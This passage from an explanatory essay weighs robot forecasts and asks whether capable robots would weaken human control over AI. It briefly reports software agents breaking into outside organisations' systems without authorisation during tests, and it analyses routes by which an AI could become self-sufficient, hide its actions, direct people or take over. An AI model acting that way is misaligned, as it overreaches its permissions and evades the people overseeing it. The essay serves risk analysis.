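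Binder answers that workers replaced by robots could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, so the need for human workers would start to slow the loop only after about four years. By then, he thinks, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. His argument holds only if people can learn those tasks quickly. If the tasks needed years of training, a shortage of skilled people could slow production much earlier.

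Economists may disagree mainly about whether production will be fully automated. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation, which would let machines replicate themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly treats ordinary forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen. On that reading, how capable robots will become matters more than the economics of what they could do afterwards.

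### Materials, energy, chips and repair

A thousandfold increase in robots would use a great deal of metal, and miners have already dug up the richest ore. The copper content of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need roughly three times as much capital per tonne if the economy grew tenfold. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its cost would slow the economy only slightly. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium, which is abundant.

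Energy is a tighter limit. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown to a few times its size, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's estimate of the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power, and to 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of batteries could not provide reliable power, Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too low. His August article puts doubling times without fossil fuels closer to two years than to one.

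Another reader thought that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by expanding early. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that a shortage might be hidden inside one of his larger industrial sectors. The reader still doubted that money could expand such a complex industry quickly. One reason to share that doubt is that chipmakers depend on unwritten know-how. Binder also conceded that growth could be considerably slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumed.

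The same problem affects reducers. A table with 402 industries averages them with other machinery, so it cannot show that one kind of gearbox has run out, whereas Epoch's count of individual parts can. Epoch's range is therefore the better guide for the first few years after a breakthrough. Binder's estimate is more useful after that, when manufacturers would have had time to make more of whatever was scarce.

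Another weak point is that nobody knows how long a humanoid robot will last under heavy use. Binder's tables include wear only on existing kinds of equipment, which typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year. If a million robots can build a million more in a year and none wear out, their number doubles in 12 months. If a third of the original robots wear out during the year, it ends with 1.67 million, and doubling takes about 16 months.

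Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. The humanoid at BMW's plant worked about 1,250 hours in 2025, equivalent to a little over seven weeks of continuous work. A robot working at a third of human speed would need more than four months of continuous work to pay for itself. That would still be an excellent investment, provided that parts such as its hands did not need replacing every month.

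### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid the loop or slow it, though slow approvals would have less effect than one might expect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that a two-year delay before the materials in a new building become useful, which corresponds to about four years of construction, raises the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4. Forethought's summary of an interview with him describes roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation. His fastest estimates are more vulnerable to slow approvals because they assume that companies spend no time on permits.

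A ban would be different because it would keep factories from opening at all. Binder thinks bans would fail because robots would make any country that allowed them much richer and stronger. If one American state banned robot factories, they would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might still allow them.

The events of 2026 partly support him. In late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds, along with related parts, citing national security and cybersecurity, An ninh Thủ đô reports. The ban did not stop Chinese companies from making robots, and it may encourage American rivals to build their own. But it could also slow those rivals if they lose access to Chinese parts, so competition between countries does not always speed up production.

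Others are less sure that regulation would fail. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. But it concludes that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments will respond or how severe the physical bottlenecks will be.

Readers also asked whether there would be enough demand for all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people who wanted output for its own sake. One commenter suggested arms races, which have no natural limit. Military rivalry is therefore more likely than consumer demand to keep an industrial explosion going.

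Businesses might also take years to adopt the new machines, as they have with driverless cars. Binder considers a delay of a few years negligible next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will happen, but the delay matters a great deal for premise 4, because safety researchers and regulators could use the time to study the first robots at work.

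## How past forecasts of robots and AI have fared

Anyone estimating how long a technology will take to be adopted can start from how long similar technologies took. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. For example, a couple who plan to renovate their kitchen in six weeks could ask how long their neighbours' renovations took. If most took three months, the couple should expect about three months too, even if their plan looks sensible, because their neighbours also had sensible plans.

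Forecasts of how widely robots will spread, and how soon, depend on which earlier technologies people compare them with. People who doubt that this will happen quickly compare robots with other physical machines, such as driverless cars, which mostly arrived later than promised. The comparison for those who expect rapid progress is with AI systems, which learned to transcribe speech, label images and write fluent prose sooner than most researchers expected. A robot run by a foundation model could fit either comparison.

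### Promises about driverless cars

In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said in a talk that his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. A year later Ford said it would mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, then president of Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and thought that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

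Urmson's deadline passed around the end of 2019, and the others passed too. Google's project became Waymo, which ran robotaxis in 11 cities by late summer 2026. But Understanding AI notes that nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car, or ride in one outside a few urban areas.

Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of them had come true. The same technical problems delayed every company, so these count as fewer than 18 separate failures. Executives who need investors also have a reason to name early dates, so the list is better evidence about company promises than about what disinterested engineers expected.

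### Where the years went

Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars, onto a California highway and safely back. By the end of 2024, passengers in San Francisco could use a service that felt like a driverless taxi. The technology took about 25 years to go from an early demonstration to a good one, and another 12 to become a product.

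The companies spent much of that last stretch working on rare errors. A car that handles 99 junctions in 100 correctly may seem nearly finished to a passenger on a test ride, but at that rate a taxi that crosses 300 junctions a day would get three wrong. According to Understanding AI, the enormous number of unusual situations on real roads was perhaps the biggest challenge the companies faced.

Growth has been much quicker since then. Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025, five by the end of that year and 11 by late summer 2026, doubling about every 11 months. The number of cities is a crude measure, since a company can enter one with a few dozen cars, and the totals are still small. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* reports that in August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

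Brooks draws a different lesson from this history, arguing that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. Waymo's cars support his argument in one respect, because the company expanded before it had fixed the last errors and still relies on people to deal with them. Remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open.

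A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how a small weakness can become a large one as a service grows. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. That had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, their requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they would need confirmation less often. In May 2026, after several safety incidents, the company pulled back from driving on freeways.

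Delivery robots have similarly relied on people. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people for every meal that a pavement robot delivers: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. The count is a little unfair, since a human courier also needs someone to hand over the meal and someone to receive it. Only the operator is extra, and how much that matters depends on how many robots one operator can watch.

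Legged robots have begun to show the same kind of late fault. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI that after long use, a few of the company's humanoids started falling over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly, and after thousands of steps the flexing began to disconnect a cable. Better AI would not have found this fault in advance, because finding it required running the robots until they broke.

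### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He worded them as "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime".

In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. By summer 2026 he knew of no robot that could do even one of those tasks repeatedly. He had also not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into a house. He had expected electric cars to reach 30 per cent of American sales no earlier than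 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent.

These successes show that the enthusiasts of 2018 were wrong, but they are weaker evidence of when things will happen. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the machine arrives early, so someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a near-perfect score so far without having provided any useful information. The "by" predictions are a harder test, and Brooks's record on them is more mixed. He correctly expected a widely recognised successor to deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and counts language models as that successor, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. He also expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but the only company then flying tourists there suspended its flights in January.

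Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that a service letting passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points would reach a major American city no earlier than 2032. Waymo offered something very close to this in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks does not count his forecast as a plain miss, because people still help the cars remotely and the cars do not always stop where passengers want. Both objections are true, but he is judging his own forecast, and a passenger who cares only that nobody is in the driver's seat would consider it wrong.

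In summer 2026 he scored seven more predictions before they were due. One was that driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. He relaxed his definition to include services with remote helpers, which made the prediction easier to disprove, but he still expected it to hold. The recent trend is consistent with his prediction. If the number of cities Waymo serves keeps doubling every 11 months, it will reach 50 in the second half of 2028.

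### Forecasts that were too slow

Progress in AI has repeatedly surprised experts. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the success of systems that learned speech recognition, image labelling and language directly from large datasets was "head spinning for most researchers, including me". Many of the AI researchers who saw no urgency in 2009, when the AAAI panel met, had changed their minds within five years. Robots also did most of the first Humanoid Olympics tasks sooner than Holson had expected.

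Physical machines have sometimes beaten expectations too. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his list and 582 times by January 2026. He calculates a growth rate of 38 per cent a year for eight years and says he did not foresee it. In an older example, the German army fired 3,172 V-2 rockets at targets in five countries within eight months of first using them in 1944.

How quickly people adopt a machine also depends on what governments do. Fully electric cars made up 89 per cent of sales in Norway in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. The American share was about a tenth of that, although the technology was the same. A forecaster who used American adoption of electric cars to predict how quickly Chinese factories would buy robots could easily be wrong by a decade.

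Brooks says that, as a general rule, new hardware takes more than 20 years to spread widely and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* he adds the example of his own research contribution from about 1985, which took 30 years to start becoming practical. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that in all his examples people had mistakenly thought "this time is different."

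That reply is a fair warning against special pleading, but it doesn't answer the reader's question about measured speeds of adoption. There is also some evidence against the rule. In 2024 Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a new technology reach deployed robots less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. But Physical Intelligence's model was folding laundry at a commercial cleaner's by February 2026, about three years after RT-2 set the pattern for such models, though it still needed some human help. And none of the technologies he bases the 50-year figure on could build more of itself. If robots ever do most of the work of making robots, as Davidson, Hadshar and Binder imagine, the history of shipping containers and household electricity will be a poor guide.

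The records of the two classes conflict less than they seem to, because they count different events. An AI benchmark is counted as beaten when a system first reaches a certain score, which is close to what the best demonstration measures in robotics. Driverless taxis are counted as having arrived only when the public can pay for rides every day. Judged by demonstrations, driverless cars were also early, since one drove safely on a public highway in 2012, three years before Urmson made his promise. Robots could therefore keep giving impressive demonstrations and still reach most kitchens later than forecast.

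### Executives and Brooks on humanoids

In March 2025 a reporter asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how people would know that AI had become ubiquitous. He said it might be when humanoid robots were wandering around, which he called "a few-years-away problem", less than five years off, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia CEO*. He expected factories to adopt them first because factory tasks are well defined. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years.

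Both forecasts could turn out to be right, because Huang's milestone is humanoids that people will notice, while Brooks's is a profitable business. A humanoid with a simple gripper could carry boxes around a factory in 2029 and still lose its owner money. Brooks's milestone matters more to the argument about pace because Premise 1 depends on useful abilities.

In January 2026 Huang made a much bolder claim, that humanoids would match human ability within the year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. By October, according to that article, even the most advanced robots were highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Elon Musk's forecast has fared better so far. In 2022 he said that people could probably buy Tesla's Optimus humanoid within three to five years (O'Brien, 2025, *Even in Silicon Valley,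 skepticism looms over robots*). He now says that public sales could begin by the end of 2027, at the end of that range.

Some founders expect progress as fast as in language models. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, says in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to string them together. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. He assumes that robots will become reliably dexterous, which Brooks doubts.

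Other people in the industry are more cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs a company that makes laundry-folding robots, compares two-legged humanoids to the Newton, Apple's hand-held computer of the 1990s. Jacobs explains in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that the Newton failed and smartphones fulfilled the same vision about a decade later. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say that learning for robotic manipulation now feels the way self-driving cars did in 2015. If robots followed the cars' timetable from that point, customers in one or two cities could buy a general household service in about 2035. That agrees with Brooks, but a robot's mistakes are less likely to kill someone than a car's, so companies may be able to sell robots that still make more mistakes.

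Brooks also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This prediction will be hard to score. He adds that dexterity may improve markedly before then, because he considers today's robots well below even pathetic. His prediction could also prove correct even if robots with simple grippers did a large share of warehouse and factory work.

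Forecasts for 2050 depend on how long growth can last. Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by then. If about 20,000 were in place in 2025, their number would have to double every 19 months for 25 years. That is much slower than the recent doubling every six months, but faster than the growth in Falcon 9 launches, which doubled about every 26 months. Brooks considers the Falcon 9 rate very high for any complex technology.

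### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, most of whom do not sell robots. They have forecast whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be sold for less than $20,000 before 2030. On 22 October 2025 the combined forecast was 45 per cent, probably from 71 forecasters, as shown beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). By 21 July 2026 it had risen to 74 per cent, from 112 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

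The forecast changed a lot in nine months, and it did so before Generalist and Skild announced in August that their robots could learn from a single demonstration. Some of the new forecasters may simply have been more optimistic than the old ones. The forecasters also cite uncertainty about how Metaculus will judge the question, which they think makes a yes more likely. A cheap robot that learned a few easy tasks from video might be enough for a yes.

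Price is the easier of the two conditions to meet. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000), and 1X already takes orders for NEO at $20,000. Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, had warned against expecting robots to become cheaper in the way computers did. Engineers halved the current in a digital circuit about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of roughly four million, but a machine that lifts loads might shrink to a quarter of its present size at best. He therefore expected prices to fall no more than fourfold. Unitree's average price fell by a factor of 3.6 in two years, probably in part because it sold more small models. Prices can also fall as factories get better at making the same machine, which his calculation leaves out.

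On another Metaculus question, only 23 forecasters had given estimates by October 2025, and together they expected people to buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. A forecast by Smart Analytics, a market research firm, adds up to about a third as many humanoids shipped for all purposes, or 1.1 million from 2026 to 2030, if growth is steady. One humanoid company's chief executive predicted far more than either, with robots in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots.

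### How to tell which class robots belong to

The most direct test is to measure how long each task takes to go from a demonstration to ordinary use. Driverless cars took 12 years to go from a good demonstration to a service in one city. Robots first performed ten of Holson's tasks at the end of 2025. Driverless cars will have been the wrong comparison if customers can buy a robot that does most of those tasks dependably by 2028, and a good one if the success rate is still poor in 2030.

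If robotics progresses the way AI has, its gains should also be broad. Improving a language model usually makes it better at many tasks at once, whereas warehouse robots have mostly improved one product and one site at a time. Physical Intelligence has reported early signs of broader progress in robots. Its π0.7 model nearly managed to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained to do. One near-success proves little, but the same result across hundreds of unfamiliar tasks would be strong evidence that robotics is following AI's pattern.

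The amount of human help robots need is easier to measure, if companies will publish it. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key number for driverless cars because it determines whether they make money, and he complains that companies do not disclose it. For a household robot, the equivalent would be the minutes of remote control per hour of work. If that number falls quickly while the number of robots rises, companies are fixing the last errors faster than they did for cars.

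Costs other than the robot may keep deployment slow even if the AI improves rapidly. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine, and that most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from it. At that ratio, making the robot free would cut the total cost by only about a fifth, far less than removing the need for a fence and an installer. Falling installation costs would therefore be a better sign of rapid adoption than falling prices for humanoids.

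Most of these tests need evidence from outside the companies, and there is still very little. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that robotics has nothing like ChatGPT, which anyone could try on the day it appeared. The first household robots that ordinary buyers can test without the maker's staff at the controls will provide better evidence about the right reference class than another year of demonstrations.

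## Why control over AI is said to depend on robots

Even if robots spread quickly, AI systems would not automatically become harder to control. Premise 3, that capable robots weaken people's control over AI, connects the two. Whether it is true depends on what that control consists of.

### What AI systems need people for

An AI model runs on chips in a data centre, which needs constant electricity. People operate the power plants, repair the lines and replace failed servers. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that the processors last about five to seven years. Even a data centre that never lost power would need new chips, which depend on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. An AI system that killed the people who do this work would lose the power and hardware it needs to run.

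AI systems depend on people for physical work, which limits what a system could gain by acting against human wishes. A system with long-term goals would have reason to keep electricians alive and willing to work. People could also use this dependence deliberately, by refusing to repair a data centre whose AI had stopped obeying them. Robots that could do the same work would remove both restraints, which is why the research note from Coefficient Giving treats the need for people to do physical work as the main limit on current AI systems.

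Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, observed that few if any robots are agile enough to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A reader quoted this in a comment on the newsletter and suggested banning robots that could do such work, partly so that "the computers still need us to maintain them". The proposal follows directly from premise 3.

But people also depend on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that infrastructure and markets could become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse, while people lose the skills they would need to take back control. A threat to stop repairing data centres would not be very credible if hospitals and food deliveries would stop too. People could therefore lose this leverage over AI without any progress in robotics.

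### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI. AI systems would reach it when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Her definition covers software and physical equipment such as chips, factories, power plants and robots.

Just to survive, AI systems would need constant repairs to their power supply and buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations to run them.

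The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If an AI system could run power stations but people still ran them all, the system might fail Cotra's test. She considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Such quick adoption seems more plausible for software companies than for mines and electricity grids, though she says AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain themselves.

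In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as a chess program now gains nothing from a human partner. She says that every major sector today would produce nothing without people. People would keep some bargaining power after adequacy, because AI systems that could barely manage alone would still lose a great deal without them.

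Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy, such as a drop in the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. She guesses that tens of millions are needed today. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep an AI system going. The table assumes, for illustration, that today's AI population needs 30 million people and that the number rises in proportion to the AI population.

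| Share of their work that machines take over | People needed for today's AI population | People needed for one 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 90% | 3 million | 300 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

The number of people AI depends on might stay the same for years despite automation. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work while the AI population grew 100-fold, AI would still need 30 million people. But an AI system that shrank could run with far fewer, so this number may overstate how much control people have over AI.

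### Two forecasts

In 2026, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* for when AI might become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, and she wrote in an earlier post that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

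Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He bases this forecast on machines he has reported on. Six years earlier, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough.

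That step alone could take all of Cotra's ten years. It would take less time if robots built most of the robots, as in the proposed industrial explosion. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become 100 million in less than seven years.

Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent and companies to automate physical and software work at the same time. She also thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing humanoids useful. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, but he doubts there would be enough good robot bodies for it to operate.

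Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Past delays with driverless cars support Lee's forecast, but the delivery robots he cites are a weaker precedent because they earn low margins. Clara Collier, who interviewed the two, suggested that companies would have a much stronger financial reason to automate chip factories than deliveries.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have never written down, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Thousands of workers know things they never wrote down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

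The blogger dnhkng calls this dependence a "silicon leash" and expects it to last at least a decade. The blogger argues that even total surveillance of an expert would not reveal why a production run seems wrong to her, and that nobody can extract that knowledge from experts who refuse to cooperate.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. If companies do this training, nobody would need to extract the knowledge by force, since the experts would be teaching the machines as part of their jobs. Lee doubts that automation would bring large gains, because he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people are there to handle unexpected faults.

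The plants of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC offer some support for his view. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, too many for people to manage without AI. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be on site. If those engineers mostly handle faults that nobody has seen before, they may be the last people an AI system could replace.

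Trial and error also takes time and is hard to hide. AI Impacts argues that an AI system would have to test its ability to run the supply chain before its survival depended on it, and that people would notice the system making chips more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That is a good reason to expect some warning, though the warning would be much less clear if companies had asked the system to make chips anyway.

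### Scattered work

Lee also doubts that a few thousand people could be enough, even with millions of robots helping, because many of the remaining manual tasks would be far apart. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain lists 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. If each site needed 50 people to cover every trade and shift, the total would be about 20,000. The true figure would probably be much higher, since workers also need food, transport and spare parts from elsewhere. But the atlas marks 32 stages where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply, so people at a few of those places could stop much of the supply chain.

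Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the scattered work. She notes that in software, engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but a single kind of model later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. If physical work follows that pattern, the rare tasks at a Chilean mine may not each need their own research project. Robots in 2026 are not yet that general, because what they learn on one task transfers unevenly to others.

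Cotra and Lee would also look for different signs of progress. Cotra wants researchers to map every human task in AI production and track how many remain, regardless of what kind of robot takes over the others. Lee would watch humanoids, because he expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and leave the rest to people. Cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if their hands were poor, since engineers could fit other machines with bigger knobs that the humanoids could turn.

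*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to track both humanoids and special-purpose robots. It predicts high demand for humanoids at first, because most equipment is designed for human workers, but argues that in the longer run it would be more efficient to adapt the surroundings to special-purpose robots. Low numbers of humanoids could therefore mean either that people are still essential or that factories no longer need people or humanoids.

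### Routes that bypass robots

AI systems might also get physical work done in other ways, most simply by directing people. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a whole society through workers who wore cameras and followed instructions from earpieces, at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and he doubts they would put up with it. AI Impacts similarly argues that it would be much harder for an AI system to persuade every group in the world with the necessary skills than to persuade a small group of its choosing.

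A small AI population might not need an electricity grid. In one scenario, a single AI system runs on a solar panel, controls two robots and scavenges more chips and panels from the abandoned world. It would not need new chip factories for a while, but the robots would have to repair each other, and the scavenged chips would eventually wear out.

The most radical route to self-sufficient AI is biological or microscopic machinery that copies itself. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop it, and so become self-sufficient before robots could run today's industry. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find something eventually, but thinks it could take decades. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he argues that living systems are too complex to predict by intelligence alone, so even a brilliant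 AI system would have to run slow experiments.

If one of these routes worked, slow progress in robotics would offer little protection. The laboratory route would still need people or robots to do the first experiments, but probably far fewer than a robot economy would need.

### Losing control without robots

Harmful loss of control may not require robots. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their software agents, which had no robot bodies, had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. But the developers still controlled the computers running the agents, so these cases fit the looser definition of loss of control better than the strict one, in which people have no clear way to regain control.

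The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, concluded that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss-of-control scenarios would require. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The summer's incidents do not refute this, since it is easier for an agent to break a rule than to survive a determined effort to shut it down. But the skills an agent would need to escape control are mostly digital, as are many of the systems it could then damage.

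Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a robot body as one of several channels through which an AI system can act, along with software, organisations and the people who follow its advice. They argue that human control requires somebody to have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. Software can prevent any of these conditions from being met, for instance by acting faster than its supervisors can read.

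Robots matter more in the most extreme case, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND who led a study of whether AI could cause it, lists four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The AI system would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that pose the threat, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. Capable robots could meet the last requirement and might help with the second.

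The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI system would not have to hurry to carry out its plans, because people would probably not regain control once they had lost it. Cotra likewise thinks that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. On this view, AI systems could become self-sufficient long after people lost control.

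This is a strong objection to the claim that AI needs robots to be dangerous, but it is weaker against premise 3. An AI system that still needed millions of workers would have to keep them cooperating, and they might stop at any time. Capable robots would shorten or eliminate this period of dependence. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing about how lasting and complete a loss of control could be than about whether one could begin.

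### Robots with no aims of their own

Another objection is that the AI inside a robot may be too limited to have goals. A model that turns camera images into arm movements may contain no information about power or politics. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes robots with narrow controllers for navigation and particular tasks from robots that carry artificial general intelligence. One policy it suggests is to ban artificial general intelligence controllers in mobile robots and drones.

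Many robot foundation models accept written commands, so even a narrow controller could take instructions from another AI system as easily as from a person. Some developers already intend to have a general model do the planning while a smaller one moves the arms. The combined system could pursue a harmful goal even if the smaller model had no goals of its own.

The robot's narrow abilities therefore protect people. Someone who hijacks a robot vacuum cleaner cannot make it dismantle a door, because it has no arms and no model of the task. For the same reason, Vermeer and colleagues recommend leaving out any sensor, joint or processor that the intended job does not require. But the wide range of tasks that general-purpose robots can do makes them both attractive to buyers and dangerous if hijacked.

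### Batteries, repairs and different makers

Physical limits also weaken any fleet of robots. Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. A rebellious fleet would soon need chargers and replacement parts, and these might not be interchangeable because different companies make the robots.

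These limits are useful now, but companies lose money on all of them and are trying to remove them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, three rival makers of memory chips, are reportedly working on common charging standards for the mobile robots in their factories (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). They hope to speed up automation and prepare for factories without staff. Common standards would let the same chargers serve any manufacturer's robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). This would remove one practical obstacle to running robots from different manufacturers without people, though it would not give anyone control of a competitor's machines.

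### People who command robots

The nearer danger may come from people who command robot forces. A ruler needs robots for fewer jobs than a self-sufficient AI system would, because he already has people to run his power stations and repair his vehicles. He only has to replace the soldiers and police who might refuse his orders.

Suppose a government relies on 200,000 armed men to put down protests. If robots let 5,000 commanders and technicians do the same work, the government can choose those 5,000 for their loyalty and pay them well. Cotra's question about how many people an AI population would need therefore also applies to a ruler. Military robots could also work with less dexterity than repair robots, since a drone doesn't need fingers and machines are already much better at moving around than at handling objects.

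Lee's reasons for doubting an AI takeover make this danger look worse. He points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained no significant political power. Their work strengthened leaders like Roosevelt and Churchill, who controlled the resources needed to use it. If AI follows that pattern, it will mostly add to the power of whoever already has money and weapons.

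This is a concentration of power, which could lead to a loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security, so governments may feel forced to keep relying on automated defences they no longer fully direct. Cotra describes the end of that process as a world in which every country depends on an entirely automated military and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. She places this stage well after AI first becomes self-sufficient, but a ruler could misuse a much smaller robot force long before then.

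It is unclear how close anyone is to building a robot army. Coefficient Giving's open questions include who is building military robots at scale and what a robot army would technically require. The study by Vermeer and colleagues excludes robots that a hostile state builds for war.

### A fixed warehouse arm

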